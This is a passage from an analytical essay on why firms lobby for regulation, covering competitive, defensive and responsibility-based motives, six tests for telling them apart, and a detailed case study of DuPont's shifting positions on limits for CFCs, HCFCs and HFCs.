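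Salop and colleagues show how rivals' opposition may affect which rule a leading firm asks for. Suppose one rule would gain the firm 100 and cost its rivals 80, and another would gain it 90 and cost them 50. If the firm could have either rule for nothing, it would choose the first. If overcoming the opposition meant spending as much as its rivals stood to lose, it would choose the second, because it would keep 40 rather than 20.

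Keeping out new entrants has been called a "better buy" than burdening established firms. An established firm has already paid for its factory and will fight to keep using it, while a potential entrant has much less to lose. Many future competitors do not exist yet, so they cannot hire lobbyists. The view that firms use regulation against their rivals is therefore more convincing when the rivals are potential entrants than when they are numerous and well organized.

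Noll's objection to Stigler applies here too, since a firm's clear gain from a rule does not show that the gain was its motive. Salop and colleagues knew of little evidence that profit-seeking alone explained environmental rules or food and drug safety rules. *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* (Pashigian, 1983) found that small plants lost ground to large ones under the pollution laws of the 1970s, but left open whether any owners of large plants had foreseen this.

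Internal documents can also be misleading. Around 1980 Scheffman worked on a Federal Trade Commission case against the major oil companies, which the commission suspected of squeezing independent gasoline sellers. The companies' papers contained many expressions of worry about the independents and hints of plans to shut them out. But the independents were gaining market share, partly because the major companies were selling them more and more gasoline.

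Salop and colleagues suggest checking whether a rule could plausibly have raised its supporter's profits at competitors' expense. If it could not, something else must explain the support. If it could, the firm might have supported the rule for that reason, but a firm that also cared about the harm would have supported it too.

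## The view that firms ask for mild rules to escape strict ones, and how the three views can be told apart

A firm may support a rule that costs it money and gives it no advantage over its rivals, because it might otherwise face a stricter one. Suppose a firm faces a 50 percent chance of a strict law that would cost it 60, so its expected cost is 30. A mild law would cost it 20. If passing the mild law would end the threat of the strict one, the firm would save 10 on average by supporting it, although it would still prefer no law at all.

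The firm gains from the mild law if

cost of mild law < chance of strict law × cost of strict law.

With these costs, the firm gains by supporting the mild law only if the strict law is more than one-third likely to pass. If the chance is 25 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 15, so the firm does better to oppose both laws.

The mild law must also keep legislators from passing the strict one later. If the chance that they will do so is more than 25 percent, the firm would be better off without the mild law. Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, found this fear among US oil and gas companies, many of which opposed federal rules on methane during the Obama administration. One company official worried that any support from the industry would bring "more regulation rather than less", which Drahos calls "precipitation risk".

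A mild law also costs firms money now, while the strict law might not take effect for years. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) found that the US firms most exposed to short-term investors opposed climate policy more than others did. Such firms may oppose a mild law even if it would save them money in the long run.

### What a firm can gain from an early mild law

Legislators who want a firm's support may let it help write the bill. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, describe how this happened with cap-and-trade, a system that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits under the limit. American Electric Power generated 84 percent of its electricity from coal and Duke Energy almost 70 percent, so neither had an obvious reason to support cap-and-trade. But by 2007, many chief executives thought that some federal limit on greenhouse gases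 was nearly inevitable. In 2009 the EPA announced that it would regulate the gases itself if Congress did not act.

Both companies came to support cap-and-trade, as did several other large polluters. Most of these companies joined a coalition whose draft became a model for the bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate. Their support depended on a generous supply of free permits, which would have let them recover most of their estimated costs, and they strongly opposed auctioning any. Jim Rogers, Duke's chief executive, said that a company that sees a parade forming in Washington can be walked over or "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, criticizes scholars for assuming that polluters preferred this kind of cap-and-trade system to no law.

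A firm can also make its offer too late. In 2007 Congress was considering a fuel economy target of at least 35 miles per gallon by 2020. US carmakers opposed it, and in the final months they proposed a slower timetable and only 30 miles per gallon for light trucks. Congress adopted the 35 miles per gallon target.

Replacing state laws with a national one can save a firm money even if the national law is no milder. If ten states each require a different test costing 3, a firm that sells in all of them pays 30. It would rather pay 20 for one national test, even a harder one. In 2011 ten carmakers publicly supported a national target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. California had been planning stricter rules, which 13 other states would have followed, and Vormedal and Meckling think the carmakers may have wanted to avoid a divided market. A firm can count on this saving only if the national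 law prevents states from setting stricter rules, a point now in dispute in AI bills.

A firm that is sued can tell a jury that it complied with federal rules, which may reduce what it has to pay even when it isn't a complete defense. Suppose a mild law would cost a firm 20 but lower its expected damages by 15. The firm would support the law even if the chance of a strict law costing 60 were only 10 percent, because avoiding that risk would save another 6 in expected costs, for a total saving of 21. The defensive explanation can therefore apply even when no strict bill is close to passing. Philip Morris hoped FDA regulation would help it in lawsuits in this way.

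Public trust is a more complicated motive. Drahos found that large oil and gas companies suffered when other companies leaked methane, because investors and the public judged the industry as a whole. Some large companies came to want a federal rule that would bind the worst performers, even at some cost to themselves. A law too weak to stop the leaks would not have repaired the industry's reputation, so a firm seeking public trust has some reason to want a law that works.

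### Forestalling a law by voluntary action

Firms can also try to prevent a law by reducing the harm themselves. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that this can work because consumers must spend money and effort to organize and campaign for a law. If firms voluntarily reduce the harm enough, a law would add too little to be worth a campaign.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 50 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 15, leaving a gain of 35. If the industry voluntarily provides protection worth 36, a law would add only 14, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The industry escapes the strict law and the public ends up better off, with 36 instead of 35.

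Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases more when the threat increased. In the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), the economist Thomas Lyon concludes that such self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public, because campaigners can still press for a law if the industry does too little.

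That conclusion assumes that people can judge how much protection they are getting. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules, especially when every company in an industry joined. If campaigners in the example mistook protection worth 10 for protection worth 36, they would not campaign, and the public would be 25 worse off than if they had.

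The chemical industry made such an effort after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A survey by the industry's US trade association found that Americans trusted the industry about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power companies. The association created Responsible Care, a program that required all its members to follow common codes on health, safety and the environment. According to Lyon, the program's main aims were to regain public trust and to forestall excessive government intervention.

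A mild law can serve the same purposes as a code and has two advantages over one. It binds companies that would have refused to join a code, and legislators who have just passed it may be reluctant to return to the subject.

### Meckling's four strategies

Meckling argues in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015) that a firm's strategy depends on whether a rule would help or hurt it and on how much pressure for regulation it perceives. Meckling used this model to study how companies behaved as the European Union created its emissions trading system.

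| | Low pressure for regulation | High pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The rule would hurt the firm | Opposition | Hedging |
| The rule would help the firm | Non-participation | Support |

A hedging firm backs a moderate rule to protect itself against a costlier one. A firm that would gain from a rule may still stay out of the debate when pressure is low, because a campaign would hurt it politically and would probably fail.

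Vormedal and Meckling later renamed hedging "strategic" support and called the other kind "sincere", meaning that the rule serves the firm's material interests. A firm that only wanted to ruin its competitors would therefore count as sincere. If a firm's support does not fit its material interests, they assume that it is responding to political pressure, but a firm that accepted a loss because it cared about the harm would look the same. Their other test, whether a firm takes the same position in different places and under different governments, is more useful here. A firm that cares about the harm should be consistent, while one that is hedging should lose interest when the threat of strict rules recedes.

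Drahos also describes companies that privately want a rule but publicly side with their trade association. Some oil and gas companies did this under Obama, partly because they needed the association's help on other issues. A firm's silence is therefore weak evidence that it opposes a rule.

### Six tests

Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, argues that scholars often accept historical figures' and interest groups' accounts of their own motives without question, and uses business groups' role in the creation of Medicare as an example. A firm's conduct is usually a better guide to its motives than its own account. The table sets out what each explanation predicts about a firm that asks for regulation.

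| Test | Responsibility for harm | Advantage over rivals | Escape from stricter treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did support begin? | When the firm learned of the harm, even without a threat of law | When the firm gained an advantage that a rule would increase | After a strict law or costly lawsuits became likely |
| Did the firm have a substitute ready? | Not necessarily | Yes, or some other advantage in complying | Not necessarily |
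| Does the text favor it over rivals? | No | Yes | Not necessarily, but it is mild for the firm |
| How did it treat stronger bills? | Supported them if they prevented more harm at a reasonable cost | Supported them if rivals would suffer more | Opposed them |
| Which firms opposed the rule? | Firms that took fewer precautions | Rivals with higher compliance costs, including careful ones | Few firms; critics outside the industry called it weak |
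| What did it give up before the law required it? | Something costly, unless rivals would have taken its sales | Little, or something that strengthened its position | Little, or just enough to reduce the pressure |

If a firm starts supporting regulation before anyone threatens a law or a lawsuit, that is good evidence against the defensive explanation. Later support is harder to interpret because new research on a hazard may alarm both executives and legislators, so a responsible firm and a frightened one may speak up at the same time.

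A firm's behavior after the threat of strict rules recedes helps to tell the three views apart. General Motors publicly supported the 54.5-mile-per-gallon target under Obama, then backed President Trump's plan to relax it. Shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election, the company supported the target again. Its position followed the politics much more closely than one would expect if it had been motivated mainly by concern about emissions.

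**A substitute.** A firm that can already sell a safer product has a clear reason to want a rule against the old one. Exelon, a power company that generated over 90 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants, expected cap-and-trade to bring it gains equal to 36 percent of its operating income. That fits the view that firms seek an advantage over rivals, but a substitute also makes it cheaper to act responsibly. In the example of the two firms and the safeguard, a firm supports a law if it gives harm a weight of more than 0.05. If a substitute cut the cost of the safeguard from 10 to 4, any weight above 0.02 would be enough.

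The lack of a substitute is more informative, because it weakens the case for a competitive motive unless the firm has some other advantage. But even firms that are well prepared for a rule may not support it. Nissan and Hyundai had the most fuel-efficient fleets of the carmakers that Vormedal and Meckling compared, at about 29 miles per gallon, but sided with Trump against California's stricter target in 2019. The carmakers on Trump's side were worried about trade sanctions, among other things.

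A firm's choice between drafts of a rule is better evidence of its motive than its support for any one draft. Suppose draft A costs the firm and its main rival 20 each and prevents 100 of harm. Draft B is the same except that it costs the rival 40. Draft C costs each of them 5 and prevents only 10 of harm. A firm seeking an advantage would choose B, and one trying to escape strict rules would choose C. A firm that cared mainly about the harm could accept A or B but would not want to settle for C.

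The aluminum producer Alcoa testified in favor of a mandatory climate law in the early 2000s. By then it had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level, and an executive stressed that the law should count past cuts when allocating permits. Such a clause would have been worth money to Alcoa, though it can also be defended as fair to companies that cut emissions early.

Free permits for a whole industry fit the defensive view better, because they lower costs for the supporter's domestic rivals too. The European Union gave its industries free permits so that they would not move production abroad, and has since created a levy on imports to replace them. *Climate hypocrisy* (2025), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, reports that the industries want to keep the free permits as well. If they succeed, they would avoid paying for most of their pollution while foreign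 competitors paid the levy, so they would also gain an advantage over those competitors.

**Stronger bills.** American Electric Power backed cap-and-trade with free permits but later opposed the Clean Power Plan, Obama's limit on emissions from power plants, as "too much too soon". A firm that had been hedging would act this way. A responsible firm might also oppose a stronger bill if it cost far more and prevented little extra harm, so it matters what the firm proposes instead. A firm concerned about the harm might propose a cheaper way to achieve the same protection, but it would not ask for an exemption for the most harmful products.

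A firm can also support a rule while letting its trade association oppose it. BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips supported cap-and-trade but stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, which worked behind the scenes against it. Exelon left the US Chamber of Commerce to protest its opposition to limits on greenhouse gases. Companies have other reasons to stay in an association, as Drahos's interviews show, so membership alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Leaving is stronger evidence that a firm wants the rule, though Exelon also stood to profit from the limits.

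**The opponents.** Alcoa's competitor Noranda Aluminum lobbied against the 2009 cap-and-trade bill and threatened to move to Mexico if it passed, according to Kennard's *Enemy of My Enemy* (2020). This suggests that the bill would have hurt Noranda more than Alcoa, which supported it. But a rule that a responsible firm wanted would also hurt its competitor more if the competitor caused more harm. The competitive explanation is more convincing if the opponents include small firms that already take good precautions and object to fixed compliance costs.

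Lyon took the divisions within US industries as evidence that companies were seeking an advantage over each other on climate policy, since an industry trying to forestall a law would have acted together. But a single firm can support a mild rule to avoid a strict one while its competitors oppose any rule. Duke supported cap-and-trade while Southern Company, another utility that faced high costs, opposed it. The defensive explanation fits best when most of an industry supports a rule and the main complaint comes from outsiders who think the rule is too weak.

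A firm that makes its product safer before it has to may be acting responsibly, but the other explanations can also account for this. Lyon points out that a firm that voluntarily reduces pollution shows regulators that it can be done cheaply, and they may then require the same of competitors for whom it is more expensive. He thinks DuPont did this with CFCs. A firm may also give up profit to prevent a law, as in the model by Maxwell and colleagues. The size of the sacrifice helps to distinguish these cases. A firm that only wants to prevent a law should stop once the pressure has eased, so continuing to give up profit after that is much better evidence that it cares about the harm.

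### Weak evidence and mixed motives

Public praise of safety barely helps distinguish the three explanations, because all of them predict it. Meetings with campaigners help just as little. A request for one national rule helps only slightly more, since any firm that sells across state lines could save money under it.

The six tests are also connected, so simply adding up their results would be a mistake. A firm with a substitute ready will often support a text that favors the substitute, and competitors without one will often oppose it. Those three results may all come from a single fact about the firm. The firm's response to stronger bills is more independent evidence, especially if a stronger bill would reduce its advantage over competitors.

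A firm may also have several motives, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose a law would cost a firm 20. The firm would gain 8 in business from weakened rivals and avoid 9 in expected costs from a stricter law, and it values the reduction in harm at 5. These benefits total 22, so the firm supports the law. If any one of them were missing, the firm would oppose it, so no single motive explains its support. Real cases are rarely this clear, but Vormedal's model of how business comes to support climate policy, in *A Snowball's Chance in Hell?*, similarly combines market opportunities, regulatory threats and uneven competition.

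A firm's motives can also change. The threat of a law may lead a firm to invest in a safer product, and that investment then gives it a reason to want the law. Dominion Resources, a power company, cut coal from 47.5 percent of its generation in 2006 to 15 percent in 2017, and defended the Clean Power Plan in court in 2016. Vormedal and Meckling attribute such changes partly to earlier regulation and partly to cheaper gas and renewable energy. The tests should therefore be based on what the firm knew and expected when it first asked for the rule.

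## DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for twelve years before it called for an international limit in 1986. The company's managers and its critics disagree about whether it changed its position because of the science, the threat of stricter US rules or the money it hoped to make from substitutes.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Researchers working for General Motors identified them as refrigerants in 1928, and DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They do not burn and are only slightly toxic, so they were much safer than earlier refrigerants such as ammonia. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean electronic parts.

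The stability that makes CFCs safe to handle also lets them survive for decades in the air. Winds eventually carry them into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃) by taking one of its oxygen atoms. In the second, the chlorine loses that oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

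### Twelve years of resistance

In 1972, before anyone had linked CFCs to ozone, DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what happened to the chemicals after they escaped into the air. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that 19 companies then formed a panel that eventually spent at least $20 million on outside research. This is some of the best evidence that DuPont took responsibility for its product, because the company faced no threat of legislation at the time.

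In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer. In a newspaper advertisement of June 30, 1975, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production" if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. This left DuPont free to decide which evidence was reputable. About two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "utter nonsense", according to *Du Pont*, a case study by the campaign group Greenpeace.

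DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research. It said CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people.

Consumers and retailers acted before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from nonessential aerosols.

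The ban left US producers with more factories than they needed. Maxwell and Briscoe show that the price of CFCs, after inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont could not cut costs enough to restore its profits. Most European governments rejected a ban, so Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and France's Atochem kept selling CFCs for aerosols. US producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. DuPont had learned that regulation in one country could hurt it without affecting its competitors abroad, and it now had less profit to protect.

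DuPont supported some environmental laws in these years. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chief executive in 1974, thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting all legislation did it more harm than good. DuPont helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which Shapiro considered much better than the bill Congress would otherwise have passed. In 1980 it broke with its trade association to support the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. According to *DuPont's Disgraceful Deeds* (Doyle 1991), an article based on a report by the campaign group Friends of the Earth, senators responded to Shapiro's support by dropping a provision that would have let victims of toxic waste sue chemical makers in federal court. DuPont therefore already knew how to trade its support for a milder law when it faced the question of ozone again.

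In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit CFCs in uses other than aerosols. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users, to oppose the plan. The Reagan administration took office soon afterwards and did not pursue the proposal.

DuPont began looking for CFC substitutes in the mid-1970s and had identified several by 1980, but they were too expensive or too toxic to compete. Doyle cites Forest Reinhardt of Harvard Business School, who found that DuPont spent $3 million to $4 million a year on substitutes in the late 1970s and "practically nothing" from 1981 to 1985. In his view, the company doubted that more restrictions were coming and knew that the substitutes would cost more. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives a much higher figure, about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s, but also says DuPont did not revive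 the program until 1986.

In DuPont's defense, the science became less alarming for a time. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that continued use of CFCs would destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the estimate to between 2 and 4 percent. But DuPont had dropped most of its research on substitutes in 1981, before those reports appeared. A company that meant to keep its promise would have wanted a substitute ready in case the evidence against CFCs grew stronger. In 1986 DuPont said it needed about five years to bring substitutes to market, roughly as long as the research had lapsed.

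### Support for an international limit

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Scientists had expected a slow global decline and had not foreseen the effect of the Antarctic winter, when a ring of winds traps air over the continent and the air becomes so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly when the sun returns. Scientists had not yet worked this out in 1985, and some still thought the "ozone hole" had natural causes.

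Demand for CFCs was also growing again, because more people were buying refrigerators and air-conditioned cars. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated the effects of this growth and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, Steed and the head of the Alliance believed that strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

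In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support a treaty to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs, though not to cut them. It saw no immediate danger from current emissions, but all the models predicted serious ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times that level, and scientists could not say how much growth was safe. DuPont also wanted any further US rules to be consistent with the treaty, which would have protected it from a repeat of the aerosol ban.

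In its statement, DuPont also complained that neither the market nor government policy had given it a reason to sell substitutes, and said it could introduce them in about five years if given "the necessary incentives".

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. European producers had wanted room for production to grow, and they feared that DuPont had made a breakthrough with substitutes. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

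DuPont's support was conditional. Its officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted ten. DuPont also relied on US negotiators to ensure that the treaty gave European producers no advantage. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont preferred a treaty weakened by compromise to a US law with a faster timetable, which is what the defensive explanation predicts.

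### What the substitutes were worth

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12. CFCs were a bulk product with thin margins, while the substitutes were hard to make and only a few large companies could expect to compete.

A substitute priced 5 to 10 times higher than a CFC would not necessarily earn 5 to 10 times the profit, because it would also cost more to make. In 1987 a team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated that substitutes would cost 3 to 5 times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 per kilogram. If a CFC sold for $1.50 and its substitute cost $6 to make and sold for $10.50, the margin on the substitute would be $4.50, or three times the price of the CFC. Some of that margin would have to pay for toxicity tests and new factories, and Maxwell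 and Briscoe put the capital needed for each substitute at hundreds of millions of dollars.

DuPont's customers could bear the higher price because CFCs were a tiny part of the products they sold. At those prices, a refrigerator containing one kilogram of refrigerant would cost only $9 more. But no refrigerator maker had a reason to pay the extra $9 while CFCs were legal and its competitors still used them. DuPont could sell the substitutes in volume only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere, so it had a direct financial interest in a treaty.

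Company officials denied that patents had influenced them, but Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, said in 1990 that the industry supported the treaty because CFCs no longer had patent protection and it could sell more profitable compounds instead. Patent expiry cannot explain the timing, because General Motors had patented CFCs by about 1930 and a US patent then lasted 17 years, so the original patents had expired decades before 1986. Their expiry does help explain why CFCs had become a low-margin product that many companies could make.

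DuPont fought the ozone theory for more than a decade and gave up most of its research on substitutes in the middle of the dispute. That is very hard to reconcile with the claim, made by some skeptics of the theory, that the chemical companies had invented the problem to sell substitutes.

There are also reasons to doubt that DuPont saw the substitutes as an easy source of profit. Falkner notes that CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987. The substitutes might also have failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in 1988 that a promising replacement for the CFC used to clean electronics had proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, and that HFC-134a, the main refrigerant substitute, needed at least five more years of tests. Steed said there were no guarantees. If HFC-134a failed, DuPont might lose its lead to a competitor.

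DuPont had a head start on CFC substitutes, but its only finished one was HCFC-22, which it already made in large quantities. HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons) contain hydrogen, which makes most of the molecules break down before they reach the stratosphere, so they do less damage to ozone than CFCs. When makers of foam food packaging agreed to give up CFCs in 1988, they chose a substitute from DuPont and Allied that reduced the threat to ozone by 95 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

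### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to honor its 1975 promise and stop making CFCs. The chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in a letter that *Du Pont* dates to March 4. He repeated the promise but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Doyle places the same words in February. March is more likely, because the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* also puts the refusal in March, three weeks before the company reversed itself.

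On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Until then, most forecasts had put such losses far in the future. McFarland was the only panel member from industry. He and Steed advised DuPont to curtail production, and on March 24 the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether as substitutes became available. Later that year Glas, the head of the Freon division, wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the transition would be complete by the turn of the century.

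DuPont's managers have always said that the company decided to phase out CFCs because of the science. One of them, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision "one time that week". The former chairman recalled in an oral history, *Richard E. Heckert* (Heckert and Bohning 1994), that the company acted three days after it received the definitive study.

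Even if all this is true, it may be weak evidence of the company's motives. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes, and that the announcement only sped up the change. If so, executives had settled the financial question two years earlier and had no need to discuss it that week. They did discuss the company's image. A vice president named Malloy argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to go first and take most of the credit.

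Heckert also recalled that DuPont could act promptly because it had been working on alternatives "all during that period". That does not fit Reinhardt's finding that the company spent almost nothing on them from 1981 to 1985.

The announcement still went further than DuPont had to go. The treaty required only a 50 percent cut and had not yet taken effect. Falkner points out that the panel's findings did not require any particular policy, and that most of the industries using CFCs continued to defend the treaty as it stood. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the head of the EPA first called for a complete phase-out in September, six months after DuPont. ICI was less impressed, and one of its managers said it had long been clear that the main CFCs would eventually disappear.

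Heckert's letter is the strongest evidence against the company's account, because it shows how much proof DuPont demanded. By March 4, measurements over Antarctica had already linked chlorine to the ozone hole. But the speed of the reversal supports DuPont. A company that only wanted delay could have commissioned another study, as DuPont had done in the 1970s.

### The later treaty rounds

The original treaty slowed the damage but could not stop it. Falkner argues that companies influenced the revisions governments made to it between 1988 and 1995 mainly through "technological power". Governments did not develop substitutes, so they relied on industry to tell them how quickly the world could give up CFCs. When a large producer said that a complete phase-out was possible, negotiators could ask for one.

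DuPont backed a phase-out of CFCs in 1988, but others soon pushed for a faster one. In April 1989 the German producer Hoechst said that it would stop making CFCs by 1995. It later moved the date to 1994 and became the first chemical company to stop. CFCs brought in only 0.5 percent of Hoechst's revenue, and the company was already moving out of cheap bulk chemicals. Germany then pressed the rest of the European Community for an early date. In London in June 1990, the Europeans proposed to end production by 1997, which DuPont doubted was possible. The United States and Japan preferred 2000, and the governments finally agreed on that date.

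In 1989 DuPont also opposed a US Senate bill for a quicker phase-out and sent its customers a "Call to Action" urging them to do the same. In January 1990 it testified that a deadline of July 1, 1996, would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about proposed laws.

Less than two years later, DuPont chose 1996 as its own deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that the company was responding to findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. DuPont executives had also urged the EPA that year to speed up the official timetable. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that US production would stop by the end of 1995.

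New scientific evidence had appeared, but DuPont's commercial position had also changed. The company had planned to begin selling HFC-134a by the end of 1990. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, so they do not destroy ozone as CFCs do. In January 1991 General Motors committed to using the compound in its 1994 cars. With a customer that large, DuPont could expect a faster phase-out to bring earlier sales of the substitute. A company concerned about ozone would also have wanted a faster phase-out once a replacement was available, so the reversal does not settle DuPont's motive, but it shows that the company's 1990 warning was a poor guide to what the deadline would cost.

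By 1993 DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, sooner than its customers wanted. US carmakers complained that 140 million cars needed CFCs for their air conditioners. The US government, worried about angry drivers, asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

### What went against DuPont

DuPont got only part of what it hoped for. Its most profitable remaining CFC was CFC-113, which electronics companies used to clean circuit boards. DuPont expected these companies to wait for a substitute, but IBM switched to warm soapy water and AT&T to a solvent made from orange rinds, while other manufacturers changed their methods so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. An environmental manager at one electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that the firm could see the ban coming and preferred to move at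 its own pace.

European aerosol makers did much the same. Chemical companies offered them HCFC-22, but they switched to hydrocarbons such as butane, which were cheaper and did not harm ozone. In refrigeration, the chemical industry had closer ties to its customers and did better. Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 the technology had 90 percent of the German household market. It did not catch on in the United States, partly because safety rules kept it out, and large commercial systems everywhere kept using HCFCs and HFCs.

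Congress also reduced what DuPont might have made from CFCs themselves by taxing the windfall profits. Environmental groups had asked for the tax because the cap on production tended to raise the price of CFCs. If the cap raised the price by $2 a kilogram and the tax was $1.50, producers would keep only 50 cents of the increase.

DuPont's most serious defeat concerned HCFCs. It had planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with them, but HCFCs still contain chlorine, and environmental groups wanted to ban many of them. In 1990 Bedsole warned Congress to be "sceptical" of claims that other technologies could replace them soon. DuPont also argued that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment and keep customers using CFCs for longer. This argument was reasonable, since a flawed substitute may do less harm than continued use of CFCs. Congress nevertheless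 limited HCFCs in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and required the eventual phase-out of HCFC-22.

DuPont had more success in the international talks. In London, governments urged each other to stop using HCFCs by 2040, and by 2020 if possible. They adopted binding limits in Copenhagen in 1992, but the US delegation won an exemption until 2030 for air conditioners in large buildings. Falkner regards this as a victory for DuPont and Atochem, the leading HCFC producers.

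Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 percent of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals switched to other fluorinated compounds, such as HFCs. For the rest, companies adopted different technology, prevented leaks or did without. Falkner doubts that the chemical industry gained overall, because it lost an established business and spent heavily on replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe believe that DuPont and the other large producers gained substantially, at the expense of small producers that could not make the new chemicals. Neither work fully accounts for DuPont's profits from the change, so the size of its gain is uncertain. In any case, DuPont's motive in 1986 depends on what it expected then, and it could not have foreseen substitutes made from orange rinds.

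### The same choice again with HFCs

HFC-134a does not deplete the ozone layer, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas. By the mid-2000s the European Union was planning to remove it from new car models, and chemical companies were developing a fourth generation of refrigerants to follow CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs.

DuPont again asked for limits on its older products. In *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, McFarland (2007), by then the company's global environmental manager, asked Congress to phase out HCFCs faster and to cap HFCs that warm the climate strongly. The year before, DuPont had announced that it had found replacements for HFC-134a in car air conditioners with about 3 percent of its warming effect. McFarland also testified that alternatives to HCFCs existed for virtually every use. In 1990, when DuPont was counting on HCFCs, it had told Congress to distrust such claims, though seventeen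 years of new technology can account for much of the difference.

McFarland also objected when China asked to expand a UN credit program. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a gas with 11,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Owners of older factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying the HFC-23, and China wanted newer factories to qualify too. McFarland pointed out that the credits were worth more than the HCFC-22, so companies might build factories just to produce HFC-23 and destroy it. The objection was sound, but it was hard to separate the public interest from DuPont's own, because the objection would also have denied a subsidy to the company's competitors.

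In slides from 2013, DuPont estimated that an amendment to the Montreal Protocol could prevent the use of HFCs equivalent to more than 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It also used the slides to promote Opteon, its new line of low-warming refrigerants. Governments adopted such an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. In 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires an 85 percent cut in the production and import of HFCs by 2036. Its supporters included Honeywell and Chemours, which both already sold replacements for HFCs. Chemours had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015.

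DuPont's campaigns followed its product cycle. It supported limits on CFCs when it could foresee selling HCFCs and HFCs, defended HCFCs while it still needed them, and supported limits on both HCFCs and HFCs when it had something newer. Perlman found the same pattern among pesticide makers. A responsible company would also wait for a workable replacement before asking for a ban, so the timing does not prove that DuPont's motives were purely commercial. But if DuPont had acted only out of concern for the atmosphere, its campaigns probably would not have matched its product cycle so closely.

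### Results, and the six tests

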